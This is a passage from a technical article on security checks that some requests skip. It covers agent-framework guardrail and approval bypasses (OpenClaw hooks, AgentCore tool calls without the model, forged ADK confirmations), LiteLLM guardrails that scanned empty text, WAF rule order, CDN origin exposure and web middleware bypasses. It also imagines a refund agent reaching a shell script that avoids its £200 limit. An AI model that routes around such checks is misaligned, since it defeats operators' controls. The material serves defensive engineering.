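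Human approval works similarly. When a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool and returns a saved state, from which the application can resume the run after someone approves or rejects the call. This also happens when the call comes after a handoff or from an agent that another agent uses as a tool. Streamed runs, in which the reply arrives piece by piece, use the same approval system.

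Attaching a check to a tool changes which routes are covered but still leaves some uncovered. OpenAI applies tool guardrails to function tools that developers create with the SDK, but not to hosted tools or to the built-in local tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. Suppose the refunds agent also has the shell tool, on a machine where the shop keeps a script for issuing refunds. The agent can then reach the payment company through the script, where the £200 limit doesn't apply. OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands, which would at least require a person to approve running the script.

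Adding a function tool can also leave a gap in the checks. If a colleague writes a tool that issues store credit, it starts with no guardrail, even though it gives away the shop's money just as a refund does. The developer has to remember to attach the limit to the new tool.

OpenAI warns that applications built with its Agents SDK don't automatically inherit Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex. Developers who want similar review must add it themselves, along with the code that enforces its decisions.

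### Routes that the usual check did not cover

OpenAI's documentation describes these boundaries, so developers who read it can plan around them. In 2026, three vendors fixed flaws that let work reach a tool by a route developers had little reason to expect.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. Operators can use a hook, meant to run before each tool call, to enforce a policy or keep an audit log. In versions before 2026.5.6, a skill command (one that invokes an add-on skill) could take a dispatch route that, unlike other tool entry points, skipped this hook. Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces the maintainers' advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-53845. The hook could protect every tool call only if all the dispatch code called it. An operator who also used the hook for audit logging would have had no record of the commands that skipped it.

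The maintainers said the impact was limited because the feature had to be enabled and reachable, and the effect depended on the operator's configuration and on whether input from less trusted people could reach the route. Someone who used OpenClaw alone probably lost little more than some audit entries, but a group that shared one installation and relied on the hook to restrain its members could have lost more.

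Version 2026.5.6 fixed the flaw. The advisory recommended that operators who had not yet upgraded avoid relying on hooks alone to control skill commands, keep lists of permitted tools narrow, and turn the feature off where nobody needed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, identifies no change that introduced the problem and so lists all earlier versions as affected. That range may overstate how long the gap existed, and it gives operators no date from which to start reviewing old activity. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-xm8q-45rh-546c* (2026), version 2026.5.18 fixed another flaw in OpenClaw's skill-command dispatch, this one affecting tool policy.

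Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a managed harness, a service that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls for a customer. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an authenticated user could make the harness run a configured tool without invoking the model, which also bypassed the security controls associated with the model call. The loop could accept a tool request from the caller as if the model had produced it. It had no reliable way to identify where each request came from, as Saltzer and Schroeder's rule required.

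The shop might instruct the model to refund only after seeing a photograph of the damage, and filter the model call for abusive or fraudulent messages. Neither check would affect a tool call that never involved the model. A limit inside the refund tool would still have applied, because the tool's code ran as usual.

AWS limited the possible impact to the tools that a customer had configured for the harness. The fix rejects tool requests that a caller supplies in the final message, before the message reaches the agent loop. This closes the route, which is simpler than adding every missing control to it. AWS runs the service, so it could fix the flaw for all customers by 31 July 2026 without any action on their part, whereas each OpenClaw operator had to install an upgrade.

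AWS's guidance for its Strands Agents SDK also shows developers how to call a guardrail at several checkpoints in an agent's run, not just at the model call. Each checkpoint has its own event, so a check on the tool step can run even if the model hasn't, provided that the tool step raises its event on every route.

The third flaw was in the confirmation feature of Google's ADK. A developer can make a tool wait for a person's yes or no, and Google uses a reimbursement tool as its example. Google's own notice, which appears in NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, names three things that ADK failed to verify when it processed a confirmation:

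- that the tool was registered to the agent that was running it
- that the tool required confirmation in the first place
- that the arguments in the confirmation matched those in the original call

The design assumed that a confirmation in the session history answered a genuine request, so an attacker who could alter the history could forge a confirmation and run a tool without authorization. If the framework doesn't compare the confirmed arguments with the original call, a shop assistant's approval of a £40 refund for a kettle, for example, could be used to refund a different amount or item.

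An attacker must alter the session history, which limits the impact, and how hard this is depends on the application. An attacker has fewer opportunities when the server stores the history itself and accepts only plain messages from users than when it accepts a history from the user's device. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists 2.5.0 as the fixed version.

The ADK flaw also shows why a list of routes should include resumed runs. ADK's human-approval feature created a way to call tools without a person's approval. When a framework pauses for approval, it stores the tool call and resumes it later, perhaps after hours. The code that resumes the call is a separate entry to the dispatcher, and every condition that applied to the original call must still hold there.

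### Endpoints that a model gateway treats differently

A company with many AI applications can route their requests through a model gateway, a server between the applications and the firms that supply the models. An administrator can set a safety check, called a guardrail, there once for everyone, but the guardrail can inspect a request only if the gateway first finds the text in it. A gateway has many endpoints, the addresses where it accepts different kinds of request, and each kind arranges its text differently. According to *Generic Guardrail API* from LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, one of LiteLLM's guardrail interfaces works with nine kinds of endpoint, including chat, image generation, speech and reranking, which sorts search results by relevance.

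LiteLLM's text guardrails had been "scanning an empty payload" on requests to OpenAI's Responses API, a newer alternative to its chat format, according to LiteLLM's *v1.91.3*. LiteLLM's shared code for extracting text didn't read the items that make up these requests, such as messages, tool calls and tool results. According to the same note, the guardrails can read the text "once again", which implies that some earlier version had inspected it. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* made the same repair to an older release line and lists the guardrails that build on the shared code, including products from Lakera, IBM and Microsoft's Azure, and LiteLLM's own detection of passwords and other secrets.

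The gateway called these guardrails, but they had nothing to inspect, so the user's text passed unchecked. This may be harder to notice than a skipped guardrail, which leaves no log entry. A guardrail that receives an empty text may record an approval, so an administrator who counted the approvals could find one for every request.

Eight guardrails or families of guardrails shared the extraction code, so one omission affected them all until a single repair restored them. Separate copies would have limited the damage from a single mistake, but the maintainers would have had to keep eight copies up to date.

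Another gap depended on how the gateway sent its replies. A gateway can stream a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, or wait and send it whole. LiteLLM lets an administrator attach guardrails to a particular model, but the contributor michelligabriele (2026), in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, found that these ran only on streamed replies. LiteLLM checks a request's metadata to decide whether to run a guardrail, and only the code for streaming added the model's guardrails to that metadata. The project merged the fix on 18 March 2026.

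If the shop's chat window streams replies and its email agent sends them whole, this gap would have left only the emails unchecked. An administrator who tested the guardrail in the chat window would have found it working.

LiteLLM also has a gap by design in its pass-through endpoints, which forward a request to another company's service in that service's own format. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints*, a request to one of these endpoints "skips the guardrail flow entirely" unless an administrator has enabled guardrails there. Once they are enabled, the endpoint also inherits the guardrails set for the organization, the team and the user's key. If the shop set an organization-wide guardrail against leaking personal data and a developer later added a pass-through endpoint for a reranking service, customers' messages would go to that service unchecked until someone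 enabled guardrails on the endpoint.

Even when enabled, the guardrail may not check the whole request. LiteLLM sends it everything by default, but an administrator can restrict it to chosen fields. If the shop chose only the search query, the guardrail would not inspect the documents sent with the query, which might contain customers' addresses.

Some of LiteLLM's administrative endpoints also lacked checks that related endpoints applied. LiteLLM lets privileged users write guardrails as Python code. It had a test endpoint that validated this code and ran it in a sandbox, but the production endpoints for creating and updating guardrails did not apply the same protections, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026). Version 1.82.0 fixed this. LiteLLM also connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The endpoint for saving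 an MCP connection required an administrator, but two endpoints for previewing one accepted any valid key, according to DepScope's list of known LiteLLM bugs. Since version 1.83.7, the preview endpoints have required an administrator too.

### Configuration errors or vulnerabilities?

All these gaps are arguably matters of configuration. OpenAI documents where its guardrails run, and LiteLLM documents that pass-through endpoints start without any. OpenClaw's maintainers also limited what their advisory conceded. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), which carries part of the advisory's text, the flaw "does not change OpenClaw's trusted-operator model". Under that model, authenticated operators, installed plugins and deliberate local execution remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as an approval or a sandbox. On this reading, operators should not have relied on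 a hook as the only barrier against untrusted people.

For practical purposes, a skipped check is a configuration error if an operator who followed the documentation could have made it run without changing the vendor's code. This is usually true of gaps in OpenAI's SDK, because the developer can attach a guardrail or an approval to the tool. It is also true of gaps in LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints, which need one setting. Operators can easily make this error when a check is off by default.

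The OpenClaw flaw fails this test because no setting is known to have made the hook run on the affected route, although an operator could turn the feature off or add another barrier. AgentCore customers could only limit which tools were available, and preventing the ADK flaw required three comparisons that the framework omitted. All three flaws were software defects, and the operator's configuration affected only how much harm they could do.

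Severity scores support part of the configuration argument. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and all scores below use version 4.0.

| Flaw | Score | Main condition for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM: guardrail code without a sandbox | 2.1, low | a privileged user, or a server with no master key |
| OpenClaw: skill commands without the hook | 2.3, low | the feature is enabled and reachable |
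| AgentCore: tools without the model | 8.6, high | an authenticated user and a configured tool |
| ADK: forged confirmations | 9.3, critical | an attacker who can alter the session history |

The high severity scores for AWS's and Google's flaws suggest that these are not all configuration errors. Google itself gave its flaw a 9.3. AWS marked its bulletin as important, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) lists a score of 8.6. The same page gives an estimated probability of exploitation below 1% and shows no entry in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. A severe flaw can be unlikely to be exploited, particularly after the vendor has fixed it for everyone.

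The scores are less precise than they look. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the OpenClaw flaw as 2.3 (low) under CVSS 4.0 but 4.3 (medium) under version 3. One difference is that version 4.0 includes whether an attack depends on special conditions in the target, and the OpenClaw flaw is scored as needing them. Google's score for ADK lists no such conditions and no required privileges, although its description says the attacker must be able to alter the session history. The score of 9.3 probably overstates the danger in an application that protects its history well.

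LiteLLM's low score may understate the flaw's severity. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), the missing sandbox could let someone run arbitrary code in the gateway's container and obtain secrets available there. This normally required a privileged user, but on a server without a master key, the gateway could treat any caller as an administrator. Correcting either this configuration error or the sandbox defect would have greatly reduced the risk.

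Another LiteLLM flaw received a severity score of 9.5. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), the gateway's access check worked out a request's route differently from the code that handled the request. The check could therefore run on the wrong route, and under specific conditions this let someone without credentials reach protected management routes. LiteLLM said most deployments were not affected, because many companies place another server in front of the gateway that corrects or rejects such requests. Both the score and the statement can be accurate, because the score measures how bad the flaw is where it can be reached, not how many installations are exposed.

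Some gaps never receive a severity score. LiteLLM's release notes listed the repair to its Responses API guardrails as an ordinary bug fix. In practice, this was a clearer defect than most, because an administrator could have configured secret detection exactly as instructed and it would still have inspected nothing. A company that installs only updates that come with a security advisory could easily have missed the fix.

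Even an accurate score can't reflect what a particular operator used the check for. The OpenClaw rating is based on a small effect on data and none on secrecy or availability, which may be right for a typical installation. If the shop ran its support agent on OpenClaw and kept its £200 refund limit in the skipped hook, the same flaw could cost it thousands of pounds.

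## Web firewalls and middleware that some requests never reach

Makers of web software have explained in unusual detail several cases where requests skip safety checks. A typical site has one set of checks in a firewall in front of the server and another in middleware inside the application, and a request can miss either set.

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects web requests and blocks those that look like attacks. The firewalls that Al-Shaer and colleagues studied compare fields such as addresses, but a WAF can also examine the requested page, the headers and form input. Many companies rent a WAF from a content delivery network (CDN), a provider whose servers sit between visitors and its customers' websites. APNIC's *Bypassing CDN WAFs with alternate domain routing* (2022) lists WAF filtering, address filtering and authentication among the features that protect the server behind a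 CDN.

When someone visits the shop's website, the browser looks up the shop's domain name and receives the CDN's address. The CDN's server applies the web firewall's rules, returns a stored copy of the page if it has one, and otherwise forwards the request to the origin server, the machine that runs the shop's software. The application's middleware runs there, followed by the code for the page. A web firewall can therefore stop an attack before any of the shop's code runs, but it usually can't determine whether a customer may edit a particular order.

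### Three rules in AWS WAF

Amazon's firewall service, AWS WAF, gives every rule in a list a unique priority number. It starts with the lowest number and continues until a match ends the evaluation or the rules run out, according to AWS's *Setting rule priority*. Whether a match ends the evaluation depends on the rule's action, as AWS explains:

- **Allow** and **Block** always end it.
- **Count** adds the request to a tally, and evaluation continues.
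- **CAPTCHA** and **Challenge** let evaluation continue if the visitor holds a valid token from an earlier test. Otherwise they end it and set the visitor a test.

If no rule ends the evaluation, the firewall applies its default action. Suppose the shop's default is Allow, and its list has three rules. The rule at priority 10 allows any request from the office's address, the one at priority 20 counts requests to the refund page, and the one at priority 30 blocks requests that contain known attack text.

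| Request to the refund page | 10: allow the office | 20: count | 30: block attack text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a refund | no match | counts it | no match | allowed by default |
| An outsider sends attack text | no match | counts it | blocks it | blocked |
| A shop assistant works from the office | allows it | not evaluated | not evaluated | allowed |
| An infected office laptop sends attack text | allows it | not evaluated | not evaluated | allowed |

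The blocking rule still works against everyone outside the office, so it isn't a shadowed rule. It would also pass most tests, unless the tester ran one from outside the office and another from inside. The count rule's tally omits the office's requests too. AWS uses a similar pair of rules to explain that an administrator may want this omission, and that anyone who wants a full tally should give the count rule the lower number.

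If the shop changes the blocking rule's priority from 30 to 5, the firewall blocks the infected laptop and the assistant can still work. The allow rule then has no effect on who gets in, because the default is Allow and the office would have got in anyway. Under that default, an allow rule can only exempt requests from the rules after it, though the person who wrote this one probably thought it granted access.

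AWS's *Recommended WAF Rule Order* warns about this and tells customers to use address allow lists "sparingly or not at all". It still puts them second in its suggested order, after protection against floods of traffic. Block lists come third, so an address on both lists gets in. Cost is one reason for the order. The rules that detect bots and fraud have the highest charges per request, so AWS puts them last, where they examine only requests that earlier rules have neither blocked nor allowed. A request that an earlier rule allows skips the bot and fraud checks, and the customer isn't charged for them.

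AWS's page gives inconsistent positions for general rate limits. Its table lists them fifth, after country blocks; the explanation below the table puts them before country blocks; and a later paragraph refers to them as position 1. This matters less because all these rules block, so a request that matches two of them fails whichever comes first. Order can still affect a rate limit's count, which includes only the requests that reach it.

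Rule groups, which are bundles of rules that an administrator adds as a unit, make the order of evaluation harder to tell from the priority numbers. Priorities inside a group apply only within that group. In AWS's example, a rule with priority 10,000 runs before a rule with priority 200 because the first belongs to a group whose own priority is 100. But an Allow inside a group ends the evaluation of the whole list, so an administrator who adds someone else's group should check it for allow actions.

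Some rules also depend on information from other rules. A managed rule (one that AWS maintains) can attach a label to a request, and a customer's rule can then act on the label. If the customer's rule comes first, it runs on every request before the label is attached, so it never detects the label.

An administrator can at least find out what happened from the logs. According to AWS, each log entry records the rule that ended the evaluation, so the entry for the infected laptop's request would show the office rule.

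### Allowing, skipping and rewriting at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, a large CDN, processes each request in phases, and its IP Access rules run before the custom rules that customers write. A request that matches an IP Access rule with the Allow action skips custom rules and rate limits. It also skips managed rules, unless the Allow rule covers a whole country. According to Cloudflare's *Rule phase interactions*, these matches don't appear in Security Events, the log where customers would look for them. A custom rule written only to log certain requests doesn't run either. The bypass is a documented feature, but someone reading that log would see no sign of it.

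Cloudflare's custom rules have a Skip action instead of an Allow action. The administrator must choose what a matching request bypasses, and everything else still evaluates it. According to Cloudflare's *Available skip options*, the firewall logs requests that match a skip rule unless the administrator turns this off.

Suppose a courier's software sends delivery updates to the shop, and one managed rule keeps blocking them as attacks. The shop could allow the courier's IP address, skip all managed rules for the delivery page, or make an exception to that one rule for the page. Any of these would stop the false alarms, but allowing the address also exempts everything else the courier's machines send from the rate limit and the shop's custom rules, without logging an event. This option is probably the quickest to set up, and once the updates start arriving, nobody has a reason to revisit it.

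Rules that depend on a path can also miss requests because Cloudflare applies URL rewrites before custom rules. If the shop rewrites `/returns` to `/orders/refund`, a custom rule for `/returns` may never match, even though visitors see that address. Cloudflare's Trace tool shows which rules an example request matches, and in what order.

### Firewall features switched off for certificate checks

Cloudflare's software contained a path exception that was too broad. Websites need certificates to encrypt traffic, and a certificate authority issues one only after confirming that the applicant controls the domain. In a common method, the authority gives the applicant a token and requests it from a fixed path on the site. When Cloudflare manages the certificate, it answers this request itself.

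Deshpande, Mitchell and Garofalo (2026) write in *How we mitigated a vulnerability in Cloudflare’s ACME validation logic* that Cloudflare switched off some firewall features for these requests because the features could interfere with the authority's request and make certificate renewals fail. Turning them off seemed safe because Cloudflare would answer the requests itself, without passing them to the customer's server.

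That assumption didn't always hold. The code turned the features off when the token matched any active validation in Cloudflare's system, even one for a different site. In that case Cloudflare had no response for the requested site, so it passed the request to the customer's server without running the firewall's rules.

Cloudflare now switches the features off only when the token is valid for the hostname in the request, which is when it has an answer to serve. Researchers at the security firm FearsOff reported the flaw on 13 October 2025, and Cloudflare disclosed it in January 2026. Customers didn't need to install anything, and Deshpande and colleagues report no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers could not have found the exception by reading their own rules, because it was in Cloudflare's code.

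### A marker that told Next.js to skip middleware

Next.js, made by the hosting company Vercel, is a framework for building websites. Its middleware runs before the router selects a page, so some developers use it to turn away visitors who haven't logged in.

Middleware can itself fetch something from the same site, which would start the middleware again and could create an endless loop. Next.js prevented this with an internal header, a line of information attached to the request, which showed the router that middleware had already run. But anyone who sends a web request can choose its headers, and the framework didn't verify that this one came from Next.js. According to Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), a request could therefore skip middleware and reach a page without, for example, the check on the visitor's login cookie. AgentCore's harness had a similar fault more than a year later, when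 it accepted a caller's tool request as if the model had produced it.

The fix validates the header and removes it if validation fails. Next.js released the fix in versions 15.2.3, 14.2.25, 13.5.9 and 12.3.5, and advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to block external requests containing the header before they reached the application. OSV's *GHSA-f82v-jwr5-mffw* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1.

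The same application could be vulnerable on one host and safe on another. Sites that companies hosted themselves were vulnerable, while those on Vercel, Netlify and Cloudflare Workers were not, because those platforms handle routing in a separate system. Nobody had designed that separation to prevent the bypass, and Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) calls the company's platform "incidentally invulnerable". Next.js also lists sites exported as static files as unaffected, but middleware never runs on those sites, so it cannot protect them.

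The postmortem explains why the repair took more than two weeks. The first report, on 27 February 2025, concerned only the old 12.x versions, so Vercel gave it a lower priority. A second message two days later extended the report to newer versions, but the engineers did not confirm the flaw until 14 March. Vercel released fixes for versions 14 and 15 within four days of that and published the advisory on 21 March. Fixes for versions 13 and 12 followed about 35 and 44 hours after the advisory. Until then, anyone on those versions had to filter the header or move to a newer release.

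Vercel says it does not recommend middleware as the only protection for a page. OpenClaw's maintainers made much the same argument about their hook. The argument has some merit, because a second check in the page would have limited the damage. But the flaw was still not a configuration error, because no documented setting would have made the middleware run on those requests.

Next.js has had other flaws of this kind. OSV's *GHSA-7gfc-8cq8-jh5f* (2024) records an earlier bypass of middleware that authorized visitors by the path they requested. The loop protection needed another fix after the 2025 repair, and Vercel's *CVE-2025-30218* reports that the company had already planned to remove that logic from middleware. OSV's *GHSA-492v-c6pp-mqqv* (May 2026) describes a flaw in which a page could receive a different route value from the one in the visible path, so protected content could appear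 without the expected check. Next.js now ignores such values when they come from ordinary requests.

A firewall in front of the application could compensate for only some of these flaws. Cloudflare customers could turn on a managed rule against the 2025 flaw. For the May 2026 flaw, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* says that no managed rule could be enabled without the risk of breaking applications. The advisory recommended that those who couldn't upgrade check authorization in the route or page itself, much as OpenAI tells agent developers to put validation next to the tool.

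### Preflight requests answered before the checks

fastapi-guard is a security library for FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. It can ban addresses, limit how fast a client sends requests and look for suspicious patterns. In versions 5.0.0 to 5.2.0, it did none of this for one kind of request.

Before a script on one website calls a service on another, the browser often sends a preflight request to check which sites and methods the service accepts under the rules for cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). Separate middleware usually handles these requests. According to the documentation for Starlette, the toolkit on which FastAPI is built, its CORS middleware intercepts preflights and responds to them itself. This is an ordinary short circuit, and it is efficient because the application has nothing to add to the response.

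The security company Aikido (2026), which published the flaw on 28 April 2026, reports that fastapi-guard's checks ran after this layer, so preflights never reached them. Even a client at a banned address could keep asking which sites and methods the service accepted, and no number of preflights would trigger the rate limit. Version 6.0.0 fixed the order.

The damage was modest, consistent with Aikido's medium risk rating. A preflight request doesn't pay a refund or return an order, and the real request that follows it still had to pass the checks. The mistake was to assume that a request that changes nothing must come from a harmless sender, when a banned sender can make one too.

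The project's 6.0.0 page for FastAPI Guard describes the library's features but doesn't mention the flaw. The equivalent packages for two other Python frameworks, Django and Flask, had a similar gap, which their release notes do describe. They use the same security engine, but their own code answered preflights early. djapi-guard's *Release Notes* (2026) say that version 3.0.0, dated 26 April, made preflights subject to the security checks, where previously banned and rate-limited clients could send them freely. flaskapi-guard's *Release Notes* (2026) record the same fix on the same day. Both list it as a breaking change, meaning that an upgrade could change how a working site behaves.

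A login check placed ahead of the CORS layer would refuse every preflight, because browsers leave login details out of preflights, and the browser would then never send the real request. Bans and rate limits can run first because they need only the sender's address. The djapi-guard repair also had to answer preflights properly for pages the site's owner had excluded from the checks, such as a page that reports whether the service is running.

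Monitoring might not have revealed the gap. Until version 2.1.0, released two days before the preflight repair, the Django package's main security checks ran and detected attacks, but a wiring fault kept their events from reaching OpenTelemetry, a common system for collecting such records. An operator looking at an empty dashboard could not have told whether there had been no attacks, the connection was broken, or a check had been skipped.

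### A rule that tested only the last part of a form

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of firewall rules that works with several firewall engines. One of its rules ran on the request but left most of it unchecked, a gap that a list of routes would not reveal.

A web form can send its contents in several parts, and each part may declare its own character encoding, the scheme that turns bytes into letters. Attackers can use unusual encodings to disguise text from filters, so rule 922110 permits only four common ones. The rule worked in two linked steps. The first went through the parts and copied each declared encoding into a temporary variable, and the second tested that variable.

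The second step was evidently meant to test every part. But the engine runs it only once, after the first step has finished, and by then each copy has overwritten the one before. OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-21876 Detail* both confirm that the rule tested only the last part's encoding. If a complaint form sent a message, an order number and a photograph, in that order, the rule checked only the photograph's encoding.

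The repaired rule saves each encoding under a different number and tests all of them. Using the parts' names instead would have reintroduced the fault, because two parts can share a name and the second part's encoding would overwrite the first's. The maintainers received the report on 2 January 2026 and released the fix four days later, in versions 4.22.0 and 3.3.8. They added 30 tests, which vary the position of the forbidden encoding and use forms of up to 15 parts.

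The engines were working as designed, so the maintainers treated the flaw as a misuse of a documented feature that others might repeat. They reviewed the other rules, found none with the same fault, and began adding a test for the pattern to their linter, a program that checks rules for mistakes before release. The test was probably more useful in the long run than the repair, since the faulty rule had stayed in place for years in a project whose contributors specialize in this work.

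OWASP CRS scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1, but the score deserves some caution. It assumes that an attack needs no user action, although one of the project's own scenarios ends with code running in a victim's browser. The maintainers also acknowledge that full exploitation requires a weakness in the application behind the firewall. The shop lost one layer of protection, and how much that mattered depended on how secure its application was.

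LiteLLM's guardrails failed in a similar way, by scanning an empty text. In both cases a log could accurately show that the check ran, so a record that a request was checked doesn't guarantee that everything in it was.

### Reaching the server without the firewall

All of this assumes that requests arrive through the firewall. The CDN protects the shop because the shop's domain name leads to the CDN, but the origin server also has its own address. If the server answers anyone who connects to that address, requests sent there bypass the firewall's rules, whatever their order. APNIC calls this a common misconfiguration. The server's public address is an entry point missing from the coverage graph.

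*Breaking WAF*, published by the security company Zafran in December 2024, measured how often servers could be reached without going through a CDN's firewall among the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue. Zafran scanned the internet and compared servers' responses to match them with the domains they served. It identified more than 140,000 domains that their owners meant to protect with a CDN's firewall, and linked 8,000 of them (about 6%) to 36,000 servers that answered directly. JPMorganChase's main website was one of the exposed domains, and the bank worked with Zafran to correct the problem.

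SecureWorld reports a narrower count from the same research that includes only domains where Zafran had high confidence. That count is 2,028 domains at 135 companies. Zafran mapped domains for only 670 of the 1,000 companies, so the share with at least one exposed domain is 20% of the companies it could examine, or 13.5% of the full list. Companies near the top of the list were overrepresented. Very large companies run more websites, so they have more chances to get one wrong.

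When a customer leaves or changes provider, some CDNs point the domain straight at the customer's own server, which reveals the address that the next provider is supposed to hide. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (September 2024) found three providers that did this. The researchers sent requests to both the domain and the suspected server and compared the responses. Of 4,766 domains, 727 (about 15%) exposed their servers. This figure isn't comparable with Zafran's 6% because it covers only three providers already known to have the problem. Neither study measured how many exposed servers had been attacked. Ullrich (2025) reported on attackers' attempts to get around CDNs in *Attempts to Bypass CDNs*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet.

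Hiding the origin server's address is a weak defence because a single leak defeats it. According to APNIC, the common remedy is to make the server accept connections only from the CDN's addresses. This blocks direct connections from most of the internet. But thousands of other customers share those addresses, so a request that came through the CDN may not have passed the shop's rules there. A stronger design also requires a credential that only the shop's own CDN configuration supplies, such as a certificate unique to the shop. The server refuses any request without it, so a forgotten route fails visibly instead of letting requests skip the checks unnoticed.

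A gateway in front of an agent's tools needs the same treatment, or it covers only the agents configured to use it.

### Routes known in advance and steps chosen during a run

Next.js and Cloudflare each had a good reason to exempt some requests, but their tests for the exemption were too loose and also matched others. Next.js treated a header as a sign that middleware had already run, and Cloudflare treated a token as a sign that it would answer the request itself. fastapi-guard exempted the right requests but skipped too many checks for them. The gap in the Core Rule Set didn't come from an exemption, and an exposed origin server is a route that its owner forgot or never knew about. Reviewing exemptions would therefore find some of these gaps, but finding the others takes tests that vary the content of a request and an inventory of the routes by which requests can arrive.

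Such an inventory is feasible for most websites. A web framework keeps a table of its routes, and some frameworks can confirm at start-up that the expected middleware is present. If the shop's site has 300 routes and each accepts two kinds of request, a test program can send all 600 combinations without logging in and list those that get a page when the site should refuse them. The list won't be perfect, as the flaws in Next.js's routing show, but it can be made before the site opens to customers.

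An agent has no equivalent table of runs. With ten tools and up to six calls, it can make more than a million sequences of calls, even without counting the arguments to each one. Nobody can test them all, and a customer may prompt one that no tester anticipated.

That number overstates the difficulty, though. If every tool call passes through a check in the dispatcher, developers don't need to predict the sequence of calls. They need to list the ways into the dispatcher, such as a model's tool call, a skill command or a run resumed after approval, and they can find those in the code much as a web developer finds routes. OpenClaw's flaw was in one of these ways in, and a complete list would have included it.

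The analogy fails for general-purpose tools. A page that changes a delivery address does one job, whereas a shell tool can run any program on the machine, including the shop's refund script. The developer can list the shell as a single route but can't list everything it can do. Checks that depend on earlier events raise a similar problem, because a refund may be acceptable only after the agent has seen a photograph of the broken kettle.

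An agent may also reach an unchecked path during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. If its refund call fails, it may try the script in the shell next, because it still has a customer's request to complete. Most visitors to a website, by contrast, follow the links its designers provided, so a page with a missing check may go unnoticed until an attacker looks for it.

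## Plugin hooks whose order is not fixed

Firewall administrators can read the order of their rules from a list, but a plugin system often has no such list because different people independently write the hooks that run at a given point. The order is unspecified when the platform's developers promise to run every registered hook but not in any particular sequence. In a milder form of the problem, they specify an order but break ties by something incidental, such as which file loads first.

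An open order matters most for a check that inspects what other plugins produce, because it has to run after all of them.

### Priority numbers in WordPress

Plugins extend WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, by attaching functions to its hooks. Some hooks are filters, which pass content from one function to the next so that each can change it. According to WordPress' *WP_Hook::add_filter*, every function has a priority number. Functions with lower numbers run first, and those with the same number run in the order they were added. The default is 10, which WordPress also uses for its own functions, so ties are common.

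When plugins attach functions to the same hook with the same priority, file names often decide which function runs first. When someone activates a plugin on a single site, WordPress' *activate_plugin* function adds it to the list of active plugins and sorts the list by folder and file name. WordPress loads plugins in that order, so if they register their functions as they load, functions with the same priority run in that order too.

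Suppose the shop's product descriptions pass through a filter with two plugins, both at priority 10. One, `content-screen`, removes email addresses so that nobody can use them to get customers to pay outside the shop. The other adds a note from the supplier, and its author might have called it `supplier-notes` or `brand-notes`.

| Stage | `content-screen`, then `supplier-notes` | `brand-notes`, then `content-screen` |
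|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Steel kettle. | Steel kettle. |
| After the first plugin | Steel kettle. | Steel kettle. Offers: sales@example.com |
| After the second plugin | Steel kettle. Offers: sales@example.com | Steel kettle. Offers: |
| Is the supplier's note screened? | no | yes |

Both plugins run in both sequences, and neither reports an error. A log would record the screening plugin running on every page. In the coverage graph, the supplier's plugin is an entry point for text, and in the first sequence that text reaches the customer without passing through a check.

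A safe order becomes less likely as more plugins add text. If four plugins add text and their names are unrelated to the screening plugin's, each has an even chance of running after it, so on average two of the four additions go unscreened. The screening plugin has only a one in five chance of running last and screening all four.

Giving the screening function a higher priority number doesn't guarantee that it runs last, because another plugin may use the same number or a higher one. WordPress's tutorial says that developers often choose 99 or even 9999 to make a function run last, though they can't know which numbers other developers have chosen. Another WordPress lesson calls the choice "a bit of a guess".

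A plugin can also remove a function that someone else registered, and WordPress's own code accounts for this. If a plugin has removed a certain function that adds links to a page's header, using that function's original priority, WordPress keeps the function switched off. Losing those links does little harm. If a plugin removed the shop's screening function in the same way, pages would still load normally, but nothing would be screened.

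### A security plugin that loads after the code it guards

A check can't run until its file has loaded, whatever its priority number. Wordfence, a firewall plugin for WordPress, at first loads as an ordinary plugin, after WordPress itself. Wordfence's *Optimizing The Firewall* warns that WordPress or another plugin may run vulnerable code before all the plugins have loaded. Requests can also go directly to some plugin, theme or core files, and then the server doesn't load the firewall at all.

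The remedy is a mode called Extended Protection, which changes the server's configuration for PHP, the language WordPress is written in, so that the firewall loads before WordPress or any other PHP file. The site's owner has to complete a short setup, prompted by a notice in the administration pages. Servers that run NGINX Unit don't support the mode, so they lack some rules that need to run before WordPress starts. This is a documented limit, not a software defect. The firewall's settings page shows which mode is active.

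WordPress has a more general way to load code early, called must-use plugins. These sit in a special folder and load in alphabetical order, before ordinary plugins. WordPress suggests them for security code, among other uses. Users can't disable them by accident from the administration pages, but those pages don't show update notices for them either, so a forgotten security plugin may become outdated.

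Early loading suits a firewall, which has to act before other code, but it would make the shop's screening plugin less effective. As a must-use plugin at priority 10, `content-screen` would register before every ordinary plugin, so it would run before any of them at that priority had added its text. It would also need a late priority to screen that text.

Hosting companies can add their own load points. On WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large sites, a plugin's load point depends on how a developer activates it, according to WordPress VIP's *Load order of plugins* (2020). Changing only the activation method may therefore change the order in which the checks run.

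### Servlet filters declared in a file or by annotation

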